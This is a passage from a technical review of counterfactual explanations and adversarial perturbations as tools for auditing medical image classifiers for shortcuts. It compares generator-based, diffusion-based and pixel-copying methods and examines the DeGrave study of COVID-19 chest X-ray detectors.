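Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding such an explanation is the same mathematical problem as finding an adversarial perturbation. Both require finding the input x′ closest to x that makes the classifier give a different answer. Unlike the income figure, which helps the applicant, an adversarial perturbation makes no sense to people.

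Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations because they spread tiny changes over many inputs and produce images that could not occur naturally. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing one pixel can change how a network classifies a small photograph, and although that change is visible and confined to one place, it explains nothing. Some adversarial images also still fool the classifier after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the world. Browne and Swift think the difference is whether the changed feature means something to the person receiving the explanation. An applicant knows what income is, whereas the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist. An explanation can also be useful when it discredits the decision, for example by showing that changing an applicant's race alters the outcome of a job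 application.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same answer. They studied tables of data, such as loan records, and assumed that the classifier behaves like a weighted sum near the input. With suitable settings, Wachter's method and the Carlini–Wagner attack then make the same change:

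δ = (s − z(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

Here s is the target score, z(x) the current logit, w the list of weights and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. For the earlier weighted-sum X-ray, the formula gives the same matched pattern of about 1/255 per pixel that raises the logit from −2 to 0. The "counterfactual explanation" then consists of brightening about half the pixels and darkening the rest by an amount no one can see. For real networks the match is only approximate, and the bound on the difference is tighter when the image starts near the threshold. Pawelczyk and colleagues also show that two methods that search with a generator solve the same problem if they share the generator and neither holds any input fixed.

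Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that the same search can produce counterfactuals and adversarial inputs, but defines them differently. An adversarial input must get the wrong label and only has to be close enough to the original. A counterfactual must be the closest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A perfect classifier would therefore have no adversarial inputs, but it would still have counterfactuals, since a scan of a healthy chest could be altered until it really showed disease. A counterfactual has to be the closest such input because a more distant one can include irrelevant changes. If a loan applicant's altered record has both a higher income and a different gender, gender may look like a cause when the change in income alone was enough.

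Freiesleben also explains why a search for the nearest image with a different prediction usually finds one that the network misclassifies. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart in it. The nearest image is therefore likely to be unlike any the network saw in training, and the network's predictions for such images are unreliable.

The two positions lead to different judgements about a chest X-ray that a classifier labels negative for pneumothorax before an alteration and positive after it.

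| Alteration | Is the positive answer correct? | Adversarial under Freiesleben's definition? | Can a radiologist name the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern; the patient has no pneumothorax | No | Yes | No |
| Faint pattern; the patient has a pneumothorax that the classifier missed | Yes | No | No |
| Chest drain added; no pneumothorax | No | Yes, if the distance limit allows it | Yes |
| Realistic pneumothorax added | Yes | No | Yes |

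The first two rows involve the same kind of pattern and are equally uninformative to an auditor, yet Freiesleben's definition puts them in different categories. The definition also depends on knowing the true label, which is often uncertain for chest X-rays. The third row counts as adversarial and is the best evidence of a shortcut in the table. If distance means total pixel change, the faint pattern will usually be the closest alteration, so the added drain would not strictly count as a counterfactual. Browne and Swift's criterion, that a person must be able to name the change, is more useful for an audit.

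### The claim that perturbations target anatomy

In May 2026, Gabriel and Yusuf amplified their faint perturbations tenfold to examine the patterns directly. They reported that the changes were concentrated in "anatomically informative regions" and concluded that the perturbations disrupt the textures the network uses to recognise COVID-19.

Gabriel and Yusuf's evidence is one figure, with no measurement or comparison. A fair test would compare the share of the perturbation inside the lungs with the share of the image the lungs cover. If the lungs cover 40% of the image and contain 40% of the perturbation, it isn't concentrated there. They could have made this comparison easily, because their dataset includes outlines of the lungs and infected areas. Repeating the measurement on a network trained with shuffled labels would show how much structure appears when there is no disease pattern to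 learn.

The formula they give makes the claim even harder to accept. It is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so larger changes cannot be concentrated in one area. Only the pattern of increases and decreases can differ between regions. An amplified map of the changes may still look emptier around the body, because software that keeps pixel values within the valid range cannot make a black background darker.

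A stronger test would apply the perturbation only inside the lungs, then only to an equal number of pixels outside them, and compare how much the logit changes in each case. Even a larger change from the lung pixels would not show which cue the classifier used, because chest drains and scanner texture also appear inside the lungs.

Gabriel and Yusuf also blurred the altered images, and accuracy fell from 61.3% to 34.7%, about what random guessing among three classes would give. This suggests that the network depended on fine detail. But they did not report the effect of blurring unaltered images, so the drop may have had little to do with the alterations.

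### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training changes what a network learns by perturbing its training images. At each step, the software searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image. Over the whole training set, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

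where J is the training loss and δ stays within the budget. A non-robust feature becomes a liability, because the perturbation can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple two-class problem to show why this can make gradients easier to read. In such a problem, an ordinary classifier weights each measurement by its average with disease divided by its variance. In the invented example above, that gives 1 for opacity and 100 for texture, so a gradient map would show almost nothing except texture. Adversarial training in effect replaces each variance v with

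v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the allowed perturbation grows. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 for opacity and 0.90 for texture. Opacity now shows up in the gradient, and stronger perturbations would increase its share. The gradient moves towards the direction that separates the average diseased image from the average healthy one, which a person is more likely to recognise. The proof covers only this simple problem, so whether the same happens in a deep network is a matter for experiment.

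Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tested adversarial training with radiologists. They trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, on knee MRI scans and on CT images of lung tumours, with perturbations of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. They also changed the networks' batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal numbers using their average and spread in each batch of images. Real and perturbed images produce different averages, so they gave each kind its own set of these layers and shared all the other weights, a method they call dual batch normalisation.

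Six radiologists then rated gradient maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it).

| Average rating | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement was large, but the best maps were still mediocre. On the rating scale, 2 means a doubtful match with the disease and 3 means a definite but partial one. Training with random noise also helped somewhat. In a separate test, one radiologist gave chest X-ray maps an average rating of 1.14 after training with weak noise, 1.35 after strong noise and 2.14 after adversarial training, so how the perturbations are computed matters.

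Han and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between ordinary networks and adversarially trained networks with dual batch normalisation. But their CheXpert test set had only 202 images, and they required p < 0.001 for significance, so they could have missed a moderate drop in AUC. On 22,433 NIH X-rays, the two kinds of network performed similarly, though the adversarially trained one did slightly worse on enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis. It was also less accurate and less stable for pneumonia on CheXpert, perhaps because only 2.4% of the images there were positive.

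Mouton and colleagues found a clearer drop in accuracy after adversarial training. Balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points across their five collections, including a fall from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. Accuracy on corrupted retinal scans rose from 27.7% to 60.9%, but the pneumonia X-rays showed no similar gain. They describe no separate normalisation layers, so their results do not test Han and colleagues' remedy. They also show a gradient map that is concentrated on the kidney in a CT slice after adversarial training. This fits the radiologists' ratings, though it is a single example.

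Filtering the training images seems to be a poor substitute for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network resisted changes of 3/255 fairly well, reaching 42.2% accuracy compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues note that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took such a gap to mean that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. Tests by Crawford and colleagues suggest that the new network had learned non-robust features again from the filtered images.

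A more basic limitation for an auditor is that adversarial training produces a different classifier, so a clear map of the retrained network does not explain the original network's diagnoses. High ratings also do not prove that a map is accurate. The radiologists judged whether it pointed to the disease, so a map that correctly showed the network relying on a chest drain would have scored badly.

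Adversarial training also leaves visible shortcuts in place. A chest drain or a laterality marker looks the same after a change of 0.5% per pixel, so it can be a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. A classifier that resists every small perturbation may still diagnose pneumothorax from the drain. In an ordinary classifier, a small perturbation will usually flip the diagnosis whether the classifier relies on the drain or on the collapsed lung. A flip alone shows that some image within a certain distance of the original gets a different prediction, but it shows almost nothing about which cue produced the original prediction.

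## Producing an altered image whose changes a person can see

To find out which cue a classifier relies on, an auditor needs an altered image whose changes a radiologist can recognise. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, describe the task as a search for the image x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), while f(x′) = y′ and x′ belongs to M

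Here d measures distance, f is the classifier, y′ is the desired prediction and M is the set of images that look like real ones. Searching for an adversarial perturbation is the same problem without M.

Nobody can write a formula for M, so most methods replace it with a generator trained on real images. The change can come from the classifier's gradient, from the differences between two collections of images, or from a user's instruction. The source matters when an auditor interprets the result, because a change based on differences between image collections may have nothing to do with the classifier.

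### Following the classifier's gradient in latent space

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, combined existing chest X-ray classifiers with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The encoder E turns the radiograph x into a list of numbers, z = E(x), and the decoder D turns the list back into an image. Latent Shift changes the list between those two steps:

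z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

The derivative is the gradient of the classifier's prediction with respect to the numbers in the list instead of the pixels. Adding λ times this gradient to the list strengthens the features that raise the prediction when λ is positive and weakens them when it is negative. Decoding the list at several values of λ gives a series of images, which the team joined into a short video.

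If λ is too small, the prediction barely moves, and if it is too large, the image becomes distorted. Cohen and colleagues chose a range of λ that lowered the prediction by 30% at one end and raised it by 5% at the other. Their search for the lower end starts at λ = 0 and goes down in steps of 10. It stops when the prediction begins to rise again or has fallen by more than 0.5, or when λ reaches −1,000. A 30% fall does not always flip the diagnosis, since a prediction that started at 90% would still be above their threshold of 50%. They found the disease easiest to recognise when the series removed it.

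An invented example shows why the change becomes visible. Suppose the classifier's logit is a weighted sum of two pixel patterns that do not overlap. Each unit of a wider heart adds 1 to the logit, and each unit of a faint scanner texture adds 10. The decoder can widen a heart but cannot draw the texture. To raise the logit from −2 to 2, Latent Shift has to widen the heart by 4 units, which anyone can see. An adversarial perturbation of only 0.4 units raises the logit as much, and nearly all of it is texture. The decoder makes the change visible but hides the texture, which is the classifier's main cue. An auditor who saw only the widening heart would wrongly conclude that the classifier worked as intended.

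The length of the latent list partly determines what images the decoder can produce. When Cohen and colleagues used a long list on an image with an enlarged heart, the changes were spotty and did not clearly affect the heart. With a shorter list, the heart grew and shrank, but with a very short one, the ribs disappeared from the image. They settled on 4,608 numbers, so the decoder can vary the classifiers' 50,176 input pixels in at most 4,608 independent directions around any given radiograph. Longer lists produced maps that overlapped better with experts' outlines of the disease, even though the images were harder to interpret, so overlap seems a poor guide to which images are useful.

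The autoencoder is trained without the classifier, so an auditor can use one autoencoder to compare several classifiers. In one comparison, a classifier from the company JF Healthcare responded mostly to the right side of an enlarged heart, while another responded to both sides.

Rebuilding an image with the autoencoder changes the classifier's prediction even when λ is zero. In tests on 500 images at a time, the average prediction fell by 0.12 for images with the disease and 0.04 for images without it. For images with pleural effusion, the JF Healthcare classifier's average fell from 0.54 to 0.32. An auditor should therefore compare the altered image with the rebuilt one. The drop also shows that the autoencoder removed or distorted something the classifier was using.

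Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025), in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, extended the method to CT scans. They encoded each slice separately, joined the rebuilt slices into a full scan for the classifier, and changed about ten slices at a time to save memory. They also stopped the search if the total change in pixel values exceeded 5%, which usually meant the edit had failed.

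They first tested a case where they knew the right answer, using a network that outlines the lungs and treating the total lung area as its prediction. Editing scans to lower that prediction made the lungs smaller, as it should. They then edited 77 scans with pleural effusion, and the classifier's average prediction fell from 0.24 to 0.15. The average for scans without effusion was 0.05, so the edits removed about half the difference.

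Thiagarajan and colleagues also searched in latent space, where only 100 numbers represented each radiograph. As they relaxed the penalty for moving away from the original, the lungs became cloudier and the predicted probability of disease rose. The changes were concentrated in the chest, which they took as evidence that the classifier had not learned shortcuts from the scanner or the background. But the input to their classifier was the 100 latent numbers, so it could not have used any detail that the encoder had dropped. The result may not hold for an ordinary classifier, whose input is the pixels.

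### Training a generator to change the prediction by degrees

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN) and made the classifier part of its generator's training. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The two train against each other, so the images gradually become more realistic.

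Their generator takes a radiograph and a desired prediction between 0 and 1, and the software assigns that prediction to one of ten equal bins. Requesting each bin in turn gives a series of images in which, for example, the heart gradually enlarges. They call this progressive exaggeration. They trained a separate generator for each of three findings: an enlarged heart, pleural effusion and oedema (fluid in the lung tissue).

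The generator's training objective has three terms. One uses the discriminator to reward realistic images, and another uses the classifier to reward images that get the requested prediction. The third rewards the generator for recovering the original image, both when the user requests the prediction the image already has and when the user requests the original prediction for an altered image.

GANs often lose small or unusual details such as pacemakers, so the recovery term includes two safeguards. It averages the error separately within each anatomical region, so that small regions count as much as large ones. It also uses an object detector to check that devices are still there after recovery. With these safeguards, the detector found the pacemaker in 52% of the altered images, compared with 40% for a generator trained with an ordinary pixel error. For other hardware, the figures were 63%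 and 32%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so these figures are rough, but many devices clearly disappeared.

Singla and colleagues wanted to keep the devices so that viewers would recognise the same patient. This can be a mistake in an audit. If a classifier diagnoses pneumothorax from the chest drain, an image without the drain would expose the shortcut, but this training makes the generator less likely to remove it.

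### Translating between healthy and diseased images

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two collections of images, such as healthy and diseased chests, without needing before-and-after pictures of the same patient. One generator, G, turns healthy images into diseased ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Each has its own discriminator. To stop the generators from replacing the patient with someone else, the training penalises any difference that remains after a round trip:

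average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a healthy image, y is a diseased one, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute pixel differences.

CycleGAN produces its images without using the classifier under audit. It reproduces whatever distinguishes the two image collections, which may include the hospital's markers as well as the disease. An auditor can then give the translated images to the classifier and see whether its predictions change. DeGrave's audit of COVID-19 detectors included such CycleGAN images.

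Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, point out that a CycleGAN would explain a classifier's decisions only if the classifier were perfect, and perhaps not even then, because a classifier can ignore some of the features that define a class. They added a term that brings the classifier into the training:

average of ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + average of ‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

C gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia", in that order. If G turns a healthy image into one with a 70% probability of pneumonia, the penalty is (0.3 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.18. The penalty reaches zero only when the classifier is certain that the altered image shows pneumonia. Mertes and colleagues chose the extreme target of (0, 1) so that people without medical training could see the changes. They note that a target of (0.49, 0.51) would keep the altered image closer to the classifier's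 threshold.

They tested both versions on 2,972 chest X-rays, using a classifier that was 91.7% accurate. Singla and colleagues had also compared their own method with a plain CycleGAN.

| Change | Success with plain CycleGAN | Success with the classifier in the training |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy to pneumonia (GANterfactual) | 34.6% | 99.8% |
| Pneumonia to healthy (GANterfactual) | 42.4% | 87.2% |
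| Enlarged heart, both directions (progressive exaggeration) | 43% | 91% |
| Pleural effusion, both directions (progressive exaggeration) | 49% | 97% |
| Oedema, both directions (progressive exaggeration) | 57% | 98% |

Mertes and colleagues counted any change of diagnosis as a success, while Singla and colleagues required the prediction to move by more than 0.8. An image whose prediction went from 0.1 to 0.7 would fail that stricter standard. The GANterfactual comparison also better isolates the effect of the added term, because the two versions differ only in that term.

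The low figures for plain CycleGAN suggest that it often changed features the classifier didn't rely on, though poor translation could also produce low figures. The high figures may be flawed too, because the added term rewards any change that shifts the classifier's output, visible or not. The generator could therefore add faint adversarial noise while also drawing a cloudy lung. Testing the images on retrained copies of the classifier, as Crawford and colleagues did with perturbations, would help show whether it did.

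He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave the classifier out. They start with two groups of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each scan into a latent vector, and a second network splits that vector into a common part and a part specific to the group. Two more networks are trained on the common part, one to identify the group and the other to predict the specific part. Training also adjusts the split to make both fail. Swapping the specific parts of a scan with a tumour and a scan without one then removes the tumour from the first and adds one to the second.

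On the brain scans, a simple classifier identified the group with 95% accuracy from the specific part and 58% from the common part, where guessing would give 50%. He and Gori tested brain scans, blood cells and retinal scans, but no chest X-rays. If most of the diseased images also carried a certain marker, it would probably end up in the specific part, whether or not any classifier used it.

### Changing one attribute at a time

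When a generator changes the heart, the lungs and the exposure together, an auditor cannot tell which of them changed the prediction. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which separates the changes. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generator with many internal settings that each tend to control one visible feature. StylEx computes these settings from an encoder's description of the original image and the classifier's output for that image.

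The training penalises the generator if the classifier's prediction for the rebuilt image differs from its prediction for the original. Without that penalty, a generator trained on photographs of the retina might leave out the small signs of disease that the classifier uses.

The search for important settings then runs as follows:

1. Raise and lower each setting on a batch of images, and record how much the logit changes.
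2. Choose the setting and direction with the largest average effect.
3. Set aside the images whose prediction changes a lot with that setting alone.
4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list of settings is long enough.

The software ignores a setting if raising it and lowering it both increase the score. The settings have no names, so people have to look at the altered images and decide what each setting does. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, gave this task to a panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists. One attribute the panel found on chest X-rays was underexposure, which was associated with predictions of abnormality. The researchers treat such findings as hypotheses, which is sensible because a setting may control two features and the panel may notice only one.

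A user can also choose the attribute in advance. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes RadCF, a generator with explicit controls for projection view, sex, age and effusion, and in one dataset for medical devices. It works in three steps:

u = T⁻¹(E(x), a)

a → a′

x′ = D(T(u, a′))

T is a learned process that turns random noise u into a latent description, given the attributes a. Running T backwards finds the noise that would have produced this patient's image with its actual attributes. The user then changes one attribute and runs the generator forwards with the same noise, which should preserve everything else about the patient.

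When the researchers changed the view, a separate network recognised the requested view in 99.6% of the images. It found the patient's sex unchanged in 94.8% but the effusion status unchanged in only 72.6%. Three other generators scored between 70.6% and 76.2% on effusion, so the checking network may be partly responsible for the low score.

These controls are more exact than text prompts, which can leave out an attribute or mix it with others. Some text-based editors confine the change to an area the user marks, but changing the view or the patient's age affects the whole chest. RadCF can show how a classifier responds to a cue the auditor already suspects, but it cannot reveal new ones because the classifier has no influence on the edit.

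### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

A classifier's gradient can also steer a diffusion model as it removes noise from an image. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedDiME*, do this in latent space. Their encoder turns a 512 by 512 image into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The software adds noise to the grid, up to step 400 of a 1,000-step scale, and then works backwards. At each step t, it does the following:

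1. Estimate the noise-free grid from the noisy one, z_t, as (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t. Here ε is the model's estimate of the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks as the noise grows.
2. Compute the gradient of a combined error, which rises if the classifier rejects the target class or if the grid moves away from the original.
3. Mark the 20% or 30% of positions where the classifier's own gradient is largest, and widen the marked area slightly.
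4. Inside the marked area, remove some noise and shift the result in the direction that reduces the combined error. Everywhere else, put back the original grid with the matching amount of noise.

Finally, the decoder turns the grid into an image. Step 3 keeps the edit within the marked area, which makes the change easier to interpret. But if a classifier relies on a faint texture across the whole image, most of that texture will lie outside the marked area and stay unchanged.

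The classifier in this method takes latent grids as input, so an auditor would have to train a new one instead of testing the one a hospital uses. On chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues only tried removing pacemakers until a pacemaker classifier changed its answer. They did not try adding pacemakers, because current diffusion models have trouble drawing them realistically. Because the classifier detected pacemakers rather than disease, their chest X-ray results do not show whether the method can explain a diagnosis.

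### Copying pixel values without a generator

Every method described so far uses a second trained model, a generator, to explain the classifier. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object that an auditor then cannot tell whether a change comes from the classifier or the generator. They propose a method that uses no generator and instead takes pixel values from images the classifier has already labelled as diseased.

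Kelly and colleagues first use a program called ReX to find which pixels were responsible for each diagnosis. ReX divides an image into four parts, blanks out every combination of them, and records which versions keep the diagnosis. It then divides the important parts further and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels, then extracts a small set that is enough for the diagnosis when everything else is blank. They call this set a sufficient explanation. A complete explanation must also be necessary, meaning that blanking its pixels in the original image changes the diagnosis.

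To alter an image that the classifier calls healthy, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Find the most similar image among those that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up the explanation for that image and make a sorted list of its pixel values, without duplicates.
3. Find the centre of the explanation and place a small rectangle at the same position in the healthy image. A clinician can choose a different position.
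4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value in the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the diagnosis has not changed, take larger steps, as long as the image stays within a set distance of the original.
6. If that fails, try a larger rectangle. Once the diagnosis changes, smooth the edges and stop.

The search starts with small rectangles and small steps, so the result is close to the smallest change of this type. The procedure is also deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same altered image.

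Kelly and colleagues tested the method on brain MRI slices and photographs of skin lesions, using every test image the classifier had called negative, rightly or wrongly. They counted an altered image as a success only if it changed the diagnosis and stayed within a given distance of the original. They measured distance in several ways, including LPIPS, which compares images by the features a trained network extracts from them, and structural similarity, subtracted from 1 so that identical images score 0. The version with complete explanations did best at short distances.

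| Images | Number tested | Success rate | LPIPS limit | Structural similarity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 560 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 277 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

With looser limits, a GAN, a diffusion model and simple pasting of the whole explanation all flipped more of the skin diagnoses by changing much more of the picture. Pasting sometimes replaced the entire lesion.

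The GAN, which used the public GANterfactual code, gave poor results. Kelly and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of images before and after alteration. The GAN's outputs were much closer to one another than the originals had been, so it was producing nearly the same picture for every patient. On the brain scans, the pixel difference between each output and its own original was also larger than the difference between 99% of the pairs of originals. A generator like this can flip almost every diagnosis without explaining any of them.

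This may not be a general weakness of GANs. Kelly and colleagues used the default settings and had brain images from 110 patients and 1,250 skin images, while Mertes and colleagues trained on 10,403 chest X-rays. Kelly and colleagues didn't test chest X-rays, where ribs, tubes and overlapping organs might make it harder to transfer pixel values from one patient to another.

Their own method also loses information that an auditor would want. The sorted list in step 2 keeps the brightness of the important pixels but discards their arrangement. The altered image can show that a bright patch in a certain place is enough for a tumour diagnosis, but it cannot show whether the classifier normally uses a tumour's shape or texture. It is also unclear how much the explanations contribute. A useful control would be to take the values from a random part of the diseased image. If that worked just as well,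 the classifier might be responding to any bright patch.

### Whether altered images should look realistic

Researchers disagree about whether an altered image has to be realistic to be a good explanation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a search without this requirement exploits the classifier's weaknesses, as adversarial perturbations do, and fails to show which features would really have to change. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) goes further and includes both realism and a strong response from the classifier in its definition of a faithful explanation. It adds that realism is not enough, because a realistic change can still exploit a local quirk that does not reflect the classifier's general behaviour.

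He and Gori think the classifier's gradient is a source of error because it can pull the image towards shortcuts and away from the real differences between healthy and diseased patients. This is a good objection if the aim is to show what a disease looks like. But an auditor wants to find the shortcuts, so this pull is a reason to keep the classifier involved in an audit.

Kelly and colleagues argue the opposite, that an audit should find out what the classifier labels as disease, even if no doctor would agree, and that a highly realistic image may hide this. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise warns that methods focused on realism often produce explanations that do not match the classifier's reasoning. The example of the wider heart and the scanner texture shows how this can happen even when the generator draws the image correctly.

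*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) takes a position between the two. It argues that an altered input should look plausible only if the classifier has learned plausible features. In its experiments, which included housing records as well as images, adding a search in latent space often made the altered inputs more plausible with little or no loss of faithfulness. These results are encouraging, but the experiments did not include a chest X-ray classifier with a known shortcut.

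Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "realistic". An image can be realistic because everything in it could appear on a radiograph. This kind of realism does not rule out visible shortcuts, since it allows a chest drain without a collapsed lung or a laterality marker in an unusual corner. An image can also be realistic because its features usually occur together, as a collapsed lung and a drain do. A generator learns to draw such combinations, which is a serious problem for an audit because the auditor is trying to separate those features.

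Without any realism, though, a radiologist may not be able to interpret the altered image. Realistic images are therefore a good way to discover visible cues, which an auditor can then test separately. They are much weaker evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts, because the generator may be unable to draw the features a shortcut relies on. Cohen and colleagues measured how much the prediction drops when Latent Shift rebuilds an image without altering it, which roughly indicates how much the generator leaves out.

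| Method | Source of the change | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Shift | The classifier's gradient, passed through a decoder | Visible features that raise or lower the prediction of an existing classifier | Fine textures and small objects that the decoder cannot draw |
| Progressive exaggeration | The classifier, during the generator's training | How the image changes as the prediction rises by degrees | Reliance on devices, which the training tries to preserve |
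| CycleGAN | Differences between two collections of images | Unexpected differences between the collections, including possible shortcuts | Whether the classifier uses any of them |
| GANterfactual | Differences between collections, plus the classifier | Differences that also change the diagnosis | Faint noise that may be doing part of the work |
| Contrastive analysis (He and Gori) | Differences between two groups of images | What distinguishes the groups, apart from what they share | Whether the classifier uses it |
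| StylEx | The classifier, one generator setting at a time | Several separate cues, including ones nobody suspected | A second feature controlled by the same setting |
| Classifier-guided diffusion (MedDiME) | The classifier's gradient at each denoising step | Cues confined to one area | Cues spread thinly across the image |
| RadCF | The user's instruction | The response to a cue the auditor already suspects | Any cue the auditor did not think of |
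| Causal explanations (Kelly and colleagues) | Pixel values that were enough for an earlier diagnosis | Small local changes the classifier accepts as disease, realistic or not | The shape and texture of the cue |

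## Reading the added patterns: the COVID-19 detectors

A CycleGAN shows how two collections of images differ, but an auditor must still find out which of those differences a classifier uses. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did both for classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They translated images between the positive and negative collections, ran the classifiers on the translated images, and then edited one feature at a time by hand. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2021), and DeGrave's dissertation gives a fuller account, with a third dataset and more tests.

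### Positives from one source, negatives from another

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many of them combined a small collection of positive images with a large, older collection of negative ones. Dataset I reproduces this practice. Its positives come from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 radiographs taken mostly from figures in scientific papers, and nearly all its negatives come from the 112,120 NIH images.

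Dataset II combines 1,596 positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ with 96,270 negative ones from PadChest. The two groups differ in more than diagnosis, although the dataset looks fairer because both sources are in the same region of Spain. The PadChest images come from a single hospital and predate the pandemic, while the BIMCV images come from several hospitals.

All the COVID-19-positive images come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another, so a network can learn to recognise the dataset without learning anything about the disease. Janizek calls this arrangement worst-case confounding in an announcement by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington.

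A short calculation shows how well such a network could do. In Dataset I, GitHub-COVID supplied all 312 positives and 96 of the 112,216 negatives. Suppose a classifier gave every GitHub-COVID image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be

(112,120 + 96/2) / 112,216 = 0.9996

In Dataset II the separation is complete, so the same rule would give an AUC of exactly 1. Some training methods try to prevent this by removing whatever reveals an image's source, but here they would also remove whatever reveals the diagnosis.

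DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 five times on each of the two datasets, with different random splits. They tested each model on new images from the same dataset (internal) and on images from the other dataset (external).

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

They say the classifier lost half its performance in the first drop, which is about right if performance means the margin above guessing. That margin shrank by 47% for Dataset I and 60% for Dataset II. The Allen School announcement wrongly describes this drop in AUC as accuracy falling by half.

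The choice of network did not explain the drop. DeGrave reports six other versions, including three designed for COVID-19. All had internal AUCs of about 0.95 or more and external AUCs between 0.57 and 0.80. Simpler networks did no better.

Differences in what the labels meant seem to explain only a small part of the drop. Images printed in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the BIMCV labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had clear lungs. When the team counted BIMCV images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

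### What the image translation changed

The CycleGANs made both lungs cloudier when they turned a negative image into a positive one, and clearer when they did the reverse. This change plausibly reflects disease, since radiologists look for the same cloudiness. It also shows that the datasets contained a real sign of COVID-19 that a network could learn.

Other changes had nothing to do with the lungs. In both directions, the CycleGANs often added or removed laterality markers and written annotations. They also changed the brightness of the image borders, which depends on the patient's position, the projection view and how the hospital processed the image. Averaging all the images in each repository showed similar differences in the markers and borders.

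The CycleGANs learned only from the images, not from a classifier. A redrawn marker therefore shows that markers help distinguish the two collections, but not that any classifier uses them.

To test whether the classifiers used the patterns the CycleGANs altered, the team gave them the translated images and kept each image's original label. The AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II, which means the classifiers usually scored an originally negative image above an originally positive one after translation. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the classifiers must therefore have relied on features the CycleGANs changed.

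DeGrave goes further and concludes that the CycleGANs altered nearly every feature the classifiers relied on. The test does not establish this, because a classifier could also have relied on unchanged features that the altered ones outweighed. It also does not show which alteration mattered, because the lungs, markers and borders changed together, along with any faint texture the CycleGANs added. Cloudier lungs alone might have reversed the ranking.

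The result is still much stronger than that of Mertes and colleagues, whose plain CycleGAN changed fewer than half of their classifier's diagnoses, although the two aren't directly comparable because an AUC does not measure how many diagnoses changed. The differences between sources in the COVID-19 datasets were probably so large that both the generators and the classifiers learned them.

### Changing one feature at a time

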